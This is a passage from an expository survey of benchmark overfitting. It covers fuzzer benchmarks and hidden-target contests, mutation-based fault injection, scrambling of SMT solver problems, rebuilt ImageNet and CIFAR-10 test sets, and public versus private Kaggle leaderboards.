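Metzman and colleagues compared their 23-hour results with week-long runs and found that the average ranks correlated at 0.93, so run length doesn't seem to affect the overall ranking much. But honggfuzz fell from second place to fifth, and Entropic, a variant of libFuzzer, rose from third to first. In Magma's week-long runs, MOpt-AFL likewise overtook honggfuzz by triggering 11 bugs that honggfuzz never found.

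Rankings can also depend on the programs and the starting inputs. *Fuzzing* (2022) treats a benchmark's result as a function of properties such as program size and the starting seeds. In FuzzBench's own tests, when Metzman and colleagues removed all the seeds, libFuzzer rose from eighth place to fourth and AFL fell from fifth to seventh, because AFL could not get past the first checks in several programs. When they instead started from the huge collections of inputs that OSS-Fuzz had built up over years, the fuzzers became nearly indistinguishable. On average, the worst covered 97 per cent as much code as the best, compared with 86 per cent in the main experiment.

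Differences in settings may also explain why the two benchmarks gave different results. AFL++ outperformed most fuzzers on FuzzBench but did about as well as AFL on Magma. FuzzBench used slightly different versions, skipped the systematic stage, and turned on an AFL++ feature that collects values from comparisons, which Hazimeh and colleagues had left off in the Magma tests. A fuzzer's rank can therefore change from one benchmark to another even if nobody has tuned it to either.

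### A contest on unseen programs

Klees and colleagues had proposed a defence against tuning before either benchmark existed. They examined the evaluations in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in all of them. A common one was a small, hand-picked set of programs, typically about seven. They showed how the choice of programs can change the result by testing AFLFast, another variant of AFL. AFLFast found more crashes than AFL in three programs from its original evaluation, but in two image and video programs that other papers had used, the difference was not statistically significant.

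Klees and colleagues suggested that a good benchmark should have a fixed part and a part that changes often. A regular contest could supply the changing part, as contests had long done for SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Entrants would not know the programs in advance, so they would have a reason to develop general techniques. After each contest, the organisers could add some of its programs to the fixed part. Klees and colleagues saw Rode0day as a step in this direction, but warned that entrants could overfit to its automatic method of inserting bugs.

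In 2023, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing (SBFT) held a contest that hid real programs. Liu, Metzman and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, describe how it worked. In the first phase, entrants adapted their fuzzers to FuzzBench and could test them privately on the public targets. In the second, the organisers ran every fuzzer on those targets and let entrants fix any remaining faults. In the third, they ran the eight entries and several well-known fuzzers on the public targets and on hidden ones that the entrants had not seen. Each fuzzer had 20 runs of 23 hours on every target. The 53 targets came from OSS-Fuzz projects:

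| | Programs scored by coverage | Programs scored by a known bug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| Hidden | 14 | 10 | 24 |

A contest with hidden programs is hard to run because developers usually need a program's source code to make their fuzzer work with it. FuzzBench keeps the code for fuzzers separate from the code for programs, so a fuzzer that worked on the public programs could run on the hidden ones without changes.

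To score coverage, the organisers divided a fuzzer's median coverage over its 20 runs by the highest coverage that any fuzzer reached in any run. If the median was 9,000 lines and the best run covered 10,000, the score was 90 per cent. Each of the other targets contained one known bug, so the organisers did not have to tell crashes apart. A fuzzer got full credit if it found the bug in more than half of its runs. If it found the bug in only 9 of 20 runs, it got no credit, because the median run had missed it.

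An entry called libAFL_libFuzzer led on 23 of the 38 coverage targets, far more than any other fuzzer. But it covered almost nothing on three programs, crashing immediately on one of them, and these failures lowered its average. HasteFuzz was more consistent and finished in the top three on 35 targets. AFLrustrust and Pastis found the most bugs, with 8 of the 15 each. HasteFuzz and the standard version of AFL++ each found 6. Plain AFL found more bugs than AFL++ despite covering less code.

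No entrant beat AFL++ on average coverage, where AFL++ scored 92.7 per cent and the best entrant scored below 90. Most entrants had built their fuzzers on AFL or AFL++, so several had modified a strong fuzzer and ended up with a lower average than the original.

This result is hard to interpret, because AFL++'s developers had been testing their changes on FuzzBench for years and 24 of the 38 coverage targets were public. AFL++ may be the better fuzzer, or it may have had an advantage on programs its developers had already used. Comparing its lead on public and hidden programs would help decide between these explanations. Liu and colleagues combined the two sets in their results and did not report this comparison, so the contest does not measure overfitting.

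The contest had most of what it needed to measure overfitting. If an entrant scored three points above AFL++ on the public programs but two points below it on the hidden ones, that would suggest the entrant had tuned its fuzzer to the public programs, provided that both sets were selected in the same way. If all the entrants did better against AFL++ on the hidden programs, it would be more likely that AFL++ was fitted to the public set. To separate tuning from a chance difference between the sets, the organisers could also have run older versions of each fuzzer and compared its gains on the two sets, as in Böhme's definition.

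Hiding the programs that made up nearly half of the final test prevented entrants from trying out changes on them. But entrants could still have used some of these programs before, without knowing they would be in the contest, because they came from OSS-Fuzz, whose projects are open source. The organisers also chose only bugs that maintainers had fixed or made public within the past year, to avoid revealing security holes.

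DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, also used undisclosed targets in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose finals were in 2025. AI-driven systems had to find bugs that the organisers had planted and kept secret from the teams. Secrecy stops a team from preparing for particular bugs, but the team can still learn how the organisers tend to plant them.

### Testing whether a ranking carries over

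Even without hidden programs, researchers can check how much a ranking of fuzzers depends on the choice of programs. They split the benchmark at random into two halves, rank the fuzzers on each half, and measure how well the two rankings agree. Because a single split may be unrepresentative, they average the agreement over many splits. Psychologists use this average, called the mean split-half reliability, to check whether the questions in a survey measure the same thing. Madadi and colleagues applied the method to FuzzBench and Magma.

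To measure the agreement between two rankings, they use Spearman's rank correlation coefficient. If there are *n* fuzzers and *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If *S* is the set of all ways to split the benchmark into two equal halves, the mean split-half reliability is

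γ = (1/|*S*|) Σ ρ(ranking on first half, ranking on second half),

where the sum runs over all the splits in *S*. A benchmark of 16 programs has 6,435 such splits. For larger numbers, Madadi and colleagues use a random sample of up to 10,000.

Take five invented fuzzers and two of the possible splits, with the rank of each fuzzer on each half:

| Fuzzer | Split 1, first half | Split 1, second half | Split 2, first half | Split 2, second half |
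|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In split 1, the differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the squares add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. In split 2, the differences are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the squares add up to 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The average ρ over these two splits is 0.5. Split 1 alone would make the ranking seem much more dependable than it is.

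For FuzzBench, Madadi and colleagues reused the data from the experiment by Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, with nine fuzzers and the 16 programs in which enough of them had found bugs. For Magma, they ran eight fuzzers on 18 test drivers, small programs that each feed inputs to part of a larger one. Both experiments had 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. They obtained these reliabilities:

| | Ranking by coverage | Ranking by bugs found |
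|---|---|---|
| FuzzBench | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Magma | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Madadi and colleagues call agreement strong from 0.7, moderate from 0.4 and weak from 0.1. By this scale, coverage rankings agree strongly on both benchmarks, while bug rankings agree moderately on Magma and weakly on FuzzBench. The fuzzer that found the most bugs in one half of FuzzBench often came fourth to sixth in the other half. Bug rankings based on one program each were almost unrelated, with an average agreement of 0.07.

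These figures somewhat understate the reliability of the full benchmarks, because each half has only half the programs. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction, estimates the reliability of the whole as 2γ/(1 + γ). This raises the figure for bugs from 0.37 to 0.54 on FuzzBench and from 0.60 to 0.75 on Magma, but coverage is still more reliable on both.

Madadi and colleagues attribute the low figure on FuzzBench to how rare bugs are and how much a fuzzer's success varies between programs. A fuzzer may do very well on one program and badly on most others, so its rank depends on which half contains that program. They suspect Magma does better because its makers deliberately collected many bugs, while FuzzBench counts whatever bugs happen to be in the programs.

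The earlier finding that coverage and bug rankings agree only moderately may partly reflect instability in the bug ranking, not just the weakness of coverage as a substitute for finding bugs. The coverage ranking from one half of FuzzBench predicted the bug ranking on the other half with an average agreement of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the bug ranking from the first half. Coverage may therefore be a better guide than an earlier bug count to which fuzzer will find the most bugs in new programs. On Magma, the two predicted about equally well.

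A benchmark's reliability does not show whether fuzzers have been overfitted to it. A bug ranking may fail to carry over from one set of programs to another, even if no developer has seen the benchmark, because each program has few bugs and suits some fuzzers better than others. Reliability can also be high despite overfitting, because a maintainer who tests every change on all of FuzzBench tunes the fuzzer to both halves at once. The halves may then agree closely while both are misleading about programs outside the benchmark.

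Combining hidden programs with random splits can help separate the effect of tuning from the effect of which programs were chosen. The 2023 contest had 24 public coverage programs, which organisers could split randomly into halves of 12 to compare fuzzer rankings between them. They could then compare rankings on 12 public programs with rankings on 12 of the 14 hidden ones. If agreement were 0.8 between the public halves but only 0.4 between public and hidden programs, the choice of programs alone would be unlikely to explain the drop, and tuning would be a likely cause as long as the hidden programs were of the same kind. Overfitting that affected all the fuzzers equally would not change the rankings, so the organisers would also have to compare gains in score.

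This would be much harder with bugs. The contest had five public bug targets, and in Madadi and colleagues' FuzzBench data, bug rankings from two sets of five programs agree at only 0.26. The contest scored bugs differently, but with so few targets, its public and hidden bug rankings could easily have disagreed even if nobody had tuned a fuzzer to either set.

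## Mutation analysis and scrambled problems: randomising the target

The organisers of the 2023 fuzzing contest had only 15 targets with a known bug, because they took each bug from a real project's records. With mutation analysis, testers can take almost any program whose source code they have and make thousands of copies, called mutants, each with one small fault. Testers have long judged ordinary test suites by how many mutants they catch. Görz and colleagues were the first to apply the method to fuzzers, and they argue that the faults are too numerous and too scattered for anyone to overfit to them.

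### Three mutants of a length check

Suppose a program copies a message into a buffer of `MAX_LEN` bytes if the message is short enough:

```c
unsigned int len = message_length(msg);
if (len < MAX_LEN)
    memcpy(buffer, msg, len);
```

A mutation tool changes one element at a time. Three of the possible mutants are:

- `unsigned int` becomes `int`. A length of nearly 4.3 billion now counts as a negative number, passes the check, and makes the program copy far too much.
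- `<` becomes `>=`. The program ignores short messages and copies only those that may not fit.
- `MAX_LEN` becomes `MAX_LEN + 16`. The program accepts messages up to 15 bytes longer than the buffer.

A test kills a mutant if it reveals a difference between the mutant and the original program. Most fuzzers detect only crashes and hangs, so Görz and colleagues used a narrower rule. They counted a kill only if the fuzzer reported a crashing input and, when they reran that input, the original program finished normally and the mutant ended with a different exit code. They reran inputs on clean copies so that a fuzzer could not score by reporting a crash every time.

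Reaching the changed code is often not enough to kill a mutant. A ten-byte message runs the third mutant's changed line, but the change has no effect. Only 15 lengths overrun the buffer, and even then the extra bytes may overwrite something unimportant. A mutant is called stubborn if it survives even though the fuzzer's inputs reach its changed code. Some stubborn mutants are equivalent, meaning they behave like the original on every input, so no test can kill them. The third mutant would be equivalent if an earlier check rejected every message longer than half of `MAX_LEN`.

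### 141,278 faults in seven programs

Görz and colleagues used 31 patterns for changing code. Some were standard ones that imitate programmers' mistakes, and others were based on a catalogue of common weaknesses in C and C++ and on recently reported vulnerabilities. The patterns include deleting a function call, shrinking a memory allocation and removing a lock. The tool applied each pattern wherever it fitted in seven programs, including the download tool curl and the JPEG encoder guetzli. This produced 141,278 mutants, but that total counts 4,822 of them twice because two of the programs test the same library.

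Fuzzing every mutant for a day would take about 387 years of processor time per fuzzer. Görz and colleagues reduced this to about four years by splitting the work into two phases. In the coverage phase, each fuzzer ran on the unchanged program 13 times, for 48 hours each time. The researchers then tried the inputs from the run with the median coverage on the mutants, which quickly removed those that crash as soon as an input reaches the fault.

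Each fuzzer then worked on the survivors, starting from its own saved inputs. To save time, Görz and colleagues put several mutations into one copy of the program if no saved input reached more than one of them. They randomly grouped the mutations that no input had reached, up to 100 at a time. Each fuzzer had one hour per group. If it killed a group, they worked out which mutation was responsible and restarted the fuzzer on the rest. Grouping cut the number of runs to 37,146. An hour is short, but the four fuzzers together killed only three of 690 stubborn mutants when given 24 hours on each one separately.

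| Fuzzer | Mutants reached | Mutants killed | Share of reached mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 30.9% | 8.8% | 28.3% |
| Honggfuzz | 30.4% | 8.7% | 28.6% |
| libFuzzer | 25.9% | 7.5% | 29.1% |
| AFL | 24.6% | 8.4% | 34.0% |

AFL's high share in the last column is misleading because AFL itself crashed on most mutants of one program, so its count of reached mutants is probably too low. AFL++ beat Honggfuzz by 91 mutants out of 141,278. That difference could easily be chance, since each score starts from a single median run.

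At least 94.4 per cent of AFL++'s kills came in the coverage phase, from inputs it had generated without access to any mutant. For today's fuzzers, the benchmark therefore mostly measures how much code they reach. Except for AFL, the fuzzers rank in the same order by kills as by coverage. Görz and colleagues see this as a challenge to fuzzer developers, who could make their tools target code where a fault is likely.

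They also repeated the experiment with AddressSanitizer, the memory-error detector. AFL++ now killed 34.2 per cent of the mutants it reached, but the share of all mutants it killed rose only from 8.8 to 9.1 per cent. In guetzli, AFL++ reached about half as many mutants as before, perhaps because AddressSanitizer slows programs down, and this kept the overall rise small. In the other six programs its kills rose by about a fifth, from 8,795 to 10,664, but a coverage score would not have shown this improvement because coverage hardly changed.

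### Tuning to the programs instead of the faults

The tool applies every pattern everywhere, so the mutants are not strictly random, and anyone who runs it on the same version of a program gets the same ones. They protect against overfitting because they are numerous and widely spread, so a developer who prepares for one fault gains only one point in 141,278.

But the seven programs are public too. A developer could run a good fuzzer on them for months, save the inputs that reach the most code, and build those inputs into a new fuzzer. Since AFL++ made nearly all its kills with such inputs, the new fuzzer could match its score almost at once and still be useless on other programs. That would be cheating, but a maintainer who honestly tests every change on the seven programs could also overfit to them, as with FuzzBench. Adding more mutants of the same programs would not prevent this.

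Developers could also tune a fuzzer to the 31 patterns. For example, it could try lengths slightly above every limit in the program, which would kill mutants like the third one above. A second benchmark made by the same method would not expose this tuning, just as it would not expose Angora's copied constants on LAVA-M. The more often real bugs resemble these mutants, the more useful the tuning would be outside the benchmark.

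Mutation analysis makes it much easier to build a second benchmark. Testers need only a program that the tool can process and that doesn't already crash, rather than a list of known bugs. At the rate of the original experiment, testing each fuzzer on a new program takes a little over half a year of processor time on average. But Görz and colleagues compared four current fuzzers on a single set of seven programs, so their results cannot show whether developers had tuned any of the fuzzers to that set. All seven programs came from OSS-Fuzz, as FuzzBench's do.

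### How high a score is possible

Görz and colleagues also describe the benchmark as safe from saturation. The best score is below 9 per cent, but most of the apparent room for improvement may not exist. In one of the seven programs, three of the fuzzers reached 88 of the 4,822 mutants and the fourth reached 86. Such close agreement suggests that no input to this program can reach the rest of the mutants.

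Many of the mutants that fuzzers reach are also unlikely to cause a crash. Görz and colleagues examined 100 that had survived the 24-hour runs. Eleven were equivalent, 84 changed the program's behaviour but were unlikely to crash it, and only five might cause a crash. If the same held for all 31,316 mutants that AFL++ reached but failed to kill, a crash could reveal only about 1,600 more. AFL++ would then have killed almost 90 per cent of the reachable mutants that could cause a crash. This estimate is rough because it rests on five mutants in a sample that gave each program similar weight. Still, AFL++ is much closer to killing all the mutants it reaches that could cause a crash than its headline score suggests.

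Fuzzers would have far more room to improve if evaluators compared the outputs of the mutant and the original, as Görz and colleagues propose for future work. The 84 mutants with changed behaviour would then count as killable. Equivalent mutants would still make the highest achievable score uncertain. Earlier studies estimate that 10 to 23 per cent of all mutants are equivalent, so a tool that killed 85 per cent of the mutants it reached might have killed every killable one or might have missed some, and someone would have to inspect the survivors to find out. This matters less for comparing two fuzzers, because an equivalent mutant lowers both scores equally.

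### Do small faults stand for real bugs?

Real bugs often involve several lines of code, so mutation analysts rely on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. Studies of real software support it, though it does not cover bugs that arise only when faults interact.

Görz and colleagues also checked their mutation patterns against the 100 most recent reported vulnerabilities whose fixes changed C or C++ files on GitHub. For 71 of them, one of the mutations would reintroduce the vulnerability into the repaired program. In one case, the fix added a check that a size was at least 4, and a mutation that changed the 4 to a 0 undid the fix. In another, the fix rejected certain network-filter rules, and a mutation that reversed the condition let those rules through again but blocked the valid ones.

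The 71 per cent figure may overstate how well the patterns cover real vulnerabilities, because Görz and colleagues had modelled some of them on recent vulnerabilities. A mutation that also breaks normal behaviour, as in the network-filter case, may be easier to notice than the original bug. The check shows that most vulnerabilities have a matching mutant, but most mutants may still be unlike any bug that a programmer would leave in a finished program.

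Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *FIXREVERTER*, tried to stay closer to real bugs. Magma's makers had reinserted particular bugs by hand, whereas FixReverter searches for any code that has the form of a typical bug fix and removes it if analysis of the surrounding code shows that this is likely to cause a bug. It looks for three forms of fix, such as a check that makes a function stop early when a value is bad. Zhang and colleagues used it to inject nearly 8,000 bugs into ten programs. Five fuzzers together found 219 of them, and 19 per cent of those were found by only one fuzzer.

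Görz and colleagues object that the three forms covered only 170 of the 814 vulnerabilities that Zhang and colleagues had studied, and that developers could tune a fuzzer to so few forms. FixReverter's bugs are less varied than those produced by mutation, but they are more likely to be real faults. Mutation testing also wastes effort on many faults that no fuzzer could detect.

### Programs with adjustable features

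Testers can also generate new programs instead of varying the faults in existing ones. Miao, Kummita and colleagues (2025), in *Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, read 25 papers on fuzzers and listed the program features that developers claimed their fuzzers handled better. They settled on seven, including the number of branches, loops, fixed byte sequences and checksums. Their benchmark, FeatureBench, has ten settings that control how strongly each feature appears. They used these settings to generate 153 small programs with one bug each, and ran 11 fuzzers on every program 20 times for up to two hours.

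In the branching programs, a number computed from the input selects one of many paths, and the bug is usually on the first. With two branches at each level, increasing the number of levels from 12 to 16 reversed which fuzzer was faster. With 12 levels, Honggfuzz found the bug almost at once and AFL++ took about six seconds. With 16, Honggfuzz took 40 minutes on average, while AFL++ took no more than about 15 seconds.

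The shape of a program also affects whether a fuzzer finds the bug. A program with 16 levels of two branches each has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths, the same number as one with two levels of 256 branches each. RedQueen, a fuzzer that looks for parts of the input that reappear in comparisons, found the bug in all eight programs of increasing depth but in only one of the 16 programs of increasing width. An average over ordinary programs would not reveal this weakness.

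The feature a program is labelled with may not be the reason a fuzzer fails on it. In one set of ten programs, each has a bug that appears after a given number of passes through a loop, up to 100,000. Plain AFL found all ten bugs, while AFL++ and a version of TortoiseFuzz that uses loops to guide its search each found two. But these programs make one pass for each byte of input, so any long enough input triggers the bug. AFL++ and TortoiseFuzz may have missed the other bugs because they do not produce long inputs, rather than because they handle loops badly.

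Miao and colleagues built FeatureBench to explain differences between fuzzers, and it would be a poor defence against deliberate tuning. Each of the eight programs in its series of increasing depth adds up a value for each character of the input, divides the sum by the program's number of paths, and goes to the bug if the remainder is 0. The numbers of paths are all powers of two, up to 65,536. An input whose sum is a multiple of 65,536 therefore triggers the bug in all eight programs, so a developer could solve the whole series with one saved file.

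### Scrambled problems for logic solvers

Contests for logic solvers offer a clearer test of randomisation, because one of the organisers tried to defeat it. An SMT solver takes a set of conditions on numbers and other data, such as *x* > 0 and *x* + *y* < 10, and decides whether any values satisfy them all. Many developers of program-checking tools use these solvers. SMT-COMP, an annual contest since 2005, takes its problems from a public library that also lists most of the answers. The organisers allow developers to tune their solvers to these problems. In a 2006 message to entrants, *final rules posted*, they called secret problems "an intriguing twist" but turned the proposal down.

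A solver could therefore win by recognising each problem and looking up the answer. The rules forbid this, and to make it harder the organisers scramble each problem. Their program removes comments, replaces the names with x1, x2 and so on, shuffles the conditions and the terms within sums, and randomly turns some comparisons round. A simplified problem might change like this:

| Original | Scrambled |
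|---|---|
| price > 0 | 100 > x2 + x1 |
| price + tax < 100 | x1 > 0 |

Weber, in *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks*, showed that the scrambler used since 2011 did almost nothing to disguise the original problems. It numbered names in order of their appearance in the original, so if "price" appeared first, it always became x1. To undo the scrambling, Weber numbered the names in every library problem the same way, then sorted the conditions and terms of both the library and scrambled versions into a fixed order, which made the two versions identical.

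Weber built a cheating solver on this principle. It looked up a short fingerprint of each sorted problem in a table of answers, so it would have been useless on a new problem. It answered all 154,238 problems from the main part of the 2015 contest correctly in 7,729 seconds. The best real solvers, chosen separately for each problem, took a total of 1,721,874 seconds, about 223 times as long, and left 482 problems unsolved at the time limit.

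The same procedure identified 30,799 of the library's 196,375 problems as duplicates that differed only in names and order. One problem appeared in 1,499 versions. A large set of targets can therefore be much less varied than its size suggests, which is also a reason to be cautious about mutant counts.

Weber proposed assigning the numbers at random, so that "price" might become x2 in one scrambling and x1 in another. Deciding whether two problems are scrambled versions of each other is then as hard in general as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Nobody knew of an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. But this result is about the hardest cases, and Weber concedes that many of the library's existing problems may still be easy to recognise. In the example, the constant 100 stays the same under any renaming. A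 long problem contains many such clues, and a cheat needs only enough of them to narrow the choice to problems with the same answer.

Weber had no reason to think anyone had cheated. Winners gain little except recognition from colleagues, and most entrants publish their code, so others could find a look-up table.

The improved scrambler took 28 per cent longer, and Weber expected the contest to adopt it in 2016. That year's rules, *11th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2016)* (Conchon, Déharbe and colleagues, 2016), kept scrambling and the ban on recognising problems, but did not specify how the scrambler treats names. Nor do the current rules, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026). Under both sets of rules, the organisers base the random choices on the sum of numbers submitted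 by the entrants and an opening value of a New York stock index from after the deadline, so neither they nor the entrants can predict or control the result.

The organisers also made a change that prevents solvers from looking up answers, even without scrambling. Until 2015 they used only problems with known answers, and critics complained that this rewarded imitation of existing solvers. Weber, Conchon and colleagues (2019) report in *The SMT Competition 2015–2018* that problems without a known answer have also counted in the main part since 2017. The organisers accept a solver's answer to such a problem unless another reliable solver disagrees, in which case they drop the problem. An error may therefore go undetected if no other solver contradicts it.

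Scrambling can also show how far a result depends on the way a problem is written. Renaming variables can greatly change a solver's running time, because the solver may use their order to decide what to try next. In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* (2019), Biere and Heule developed a method for gradually increasing the scrambling of SAT problems. If a solver gets much slower as the scrambling increases, its speed depended on the original order. That could be a sign of tuning, but the order may also contain useful information, for example if related variables are close together.

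### Surface, location and kind

Randomisation protects a benchmark only if it changes the feature that a shortcut depends on. New names defeat a solver that searches for the original text, but not one whose settings suit the library's problems, because the scrambled problem has the same structure. Maths tests for language models have the same limit when only the names and numbers in a fixed template change.

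Moving a fault makes a list of known bugs useless, but the program and the type of check stay the same. This is why fuzzers that copied constants did well on LAVA's new bugs, and why saved inputs would do well on new mutants of an old program. To detect these shortcuts, testers must change the programs or the kind of fault.

Testers can change these things one at a time to find out what a tool has been fitted to. Suppose a solver solves 90 per cent of a library's problems, 89 per cent after thorough scrambling, 87 per cent of new problems from the same sources, and 60 per cent of problems from a new source. It is not looking up answers, and it has hardly overfitted to the individual problems. It may be fitted to the old sources, or the new source may be harder. Testing other solvers on the same four sets would help to decide, because a harder source should lower their scores too.

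To allow for new kinds of problem, the contest's organisers, Winterer and colleagues, include at least one problem from each new source when they sample from a large group. But in 2026 they began using the previous year's library so that all entrants would have had the same chance to see the problems, which gives every developer longer to tune to them.

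## ImageNet, Kaggle and GSM8K: rebuilding the test to measure the gap

None of the fuzzing studies compared a tool's gains on a public benchmark with its gains on a matching hidden one. Machine-learning researchers have come closer by building a new test, following the same procedure as the original, and scoring existing models on both. In the best-known early example, from 2019, researchers did this for image classifiers, which are models that choose a label for a picture.

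### New images for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. Recht and colleagues point out that developers commonly adjusted their models' settings by checking scores on the test images.

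For CIFAR-10, the team chose new pictures from the same large collection the original makers had used and matched the keywords within each class. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals, since cars and mobile phones have changed in appearance. Two graduate students on the team then removed CIFAR-10 pictures that did not fit their class, following the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that belonged to a given class. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 pictures, and the new ImageNet set had 10,000.

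All the models scored lower on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But their order hardly changed:

| Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
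| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

### Overfitting or harder pictures?

Let *A* be a model's score on the original pictures and *A*′ its score on the new ones. Let *T* and *T*′ be the scores it would get on an unlimited supply of pictures from the original and the new procedure. The drop then has three parts:

*A* − *A*′ = (*A* − *T*) + (*T* − *T*′) + (*T*′ − *A*′)

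The first part is the effect of tuning to the original pictures, the second is any difference in difficulty between the original and new pictures, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new pictures, chance accounts for about one point either way, so it cannot explain an 11-point drop.

One model's drop can't separate tuning from difficulty, but a series of models can. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test pictures. If tuning had produced their gains, those gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, the scores closely followed the line

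new score = 1.69 × original score − 72.7.

A model that improved from 90 to 95 per cent on the original pictures would therefore improve from about 79 to 88 per cent on the new ones. On ImageNet, each additional point on the original set corresponded to about 1.1 additional points on the new set.

Harder pictures would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues illustrate it with a simple mathematical model in which a classifier has a skill *s*, and the pictures have difficulties that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's expected accuracy is

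Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the fraction is 2 for a strong classifier and 1 for a weak one, they score 97.7 and 84.1 per cent. If harder pictures lower both fractions by 0.5, the scores become 93.3 and 69.1 per cent. The strong classifier loses about 4 points and the weak one 15, and their order stays the same.

This also means that a slope above 1 does not rule out mild overfitting, because harder pictures could have hidden it. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning may also have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. But their results do rule out the more worrying possibility that the later gains existed only on the original test pictures.

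"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested the effect of difficulty by making three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same candidates. All the pictures had correct labels, but the versions differed in the average share of workers who had selected each picture. When that share was 93 per cent, models scored 2 points higher than on the original set. At 85 per cent they scored 3 points lower, and at 73 per cent almost 12 points lower. A seemingly minor data-cleaning choice therefore moved scores by about 14 points, roughly the range of scores among the neural networks that came after AlexNet.

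Worker agreement can't be the whole explanation. On average, 71 per cent of workers had selected each picture in the original set, so the 73 per cent version should have been about equally difficult, but it is the version with the large drop. Each picture's figure may come from as few as ten workers, so the two sets may differ more than their averages do. Recht and colleagues could not say what made the new pictures harder for the models.

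The ranking also held in a later, harsher test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that its creators designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs finished in the same order. Because of the retraining, the result is evidence about the designs, not about any particular trained model. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that ten years of competition had only produced designs that suited ImageNet's test pictures.

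### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, avoids the problem of unequal difficulty by randomly splitting each test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the items without seeing the answers or knowing which part each item is in. During the contest, the site shows only the public score, so contestants can tune to it but get no feedback on the private score, which decides the winner. Because the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so the middle term in the equation above disappears.

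In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a companion study also from 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The largest contest they examined closely had 35,247. In nearly all of the 34 contests that measured plain accuracy, private scores rose in step with public ones. The four largest gave entrants the most chance to adapt to the public items, but even among the top tenth of submissions in those contests, typical gaps were at most about one percentage point.

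Five of the 34 contests had noticeably higher public scores than private ones. In one, the organisers confirmed that they had not split the items purely at random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people. The other three had very small test sets, one with 90 public items and the others with 209 and 100 private items. In these five contests, the gap shrank among the very best submissions, although tuning should have made it grow.

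Roelofs and colleagues also calculated, for each gap they saw, how often a random split would produce one as large. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, especially among the top submissions and least among each team's first submission. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern, but similar submissions from many teams could also produce clusters of similar gaps. The effect was too small to change the general conclusions from the contests. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test items as reasonable protection against overfitting.

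A determined team can still overfit to a public leaderboard. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in simulated physics data, a team led by Luboš Motl reached first place on the public leaderboard by semi-automatically adjusting its settings to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team's public score peaked sharply at the chosen settings, but its private score did not. The team finished eighth out of nearly 2,000 participants. The survey by Roelofs and colleagues did not cover this contest because its scoring rule was specific to physics.

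More recent work treats the gap as something to guard against, even if it is usually small. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, ranks them against the private leaderboards because its makers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots only the contests with the widest average gaps, so the plot shows that large gaps occur but not how common they are.

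### Why repeated scoring did so little harm

Part of the explanation is that many of the test sets were large. Suppose all 35,247 submissions to Kaggle's largest accuracy contest had been equally good, with independent errors. The public part of the test set had 249,344 items, so the standard error of a score was at most 0.1 percentage points. The highest of *k* scores typically exceeds the average by no more than about √(2 ln *k*) standard errors, here 4.6. The top score would then have exceeded the submission's true accuracy by less than half a point. With only 100 test items, it could have done so by more than 20 points.

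Another explanation is that competing models resemble one another. If two hypothetical models each get 80 per cent of 1,000 items right and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32 per cent of items, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.32/1,000), or 1.8 points. If they make mostly the same errors and disagree on only 4 per cent of items, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, so a developer who picks the higher scorer benefits from only about a third as much luck. Recht and colleagues found that neural networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, and Roelofs and colleagues think that many Kaggle contestants used the same standard software.

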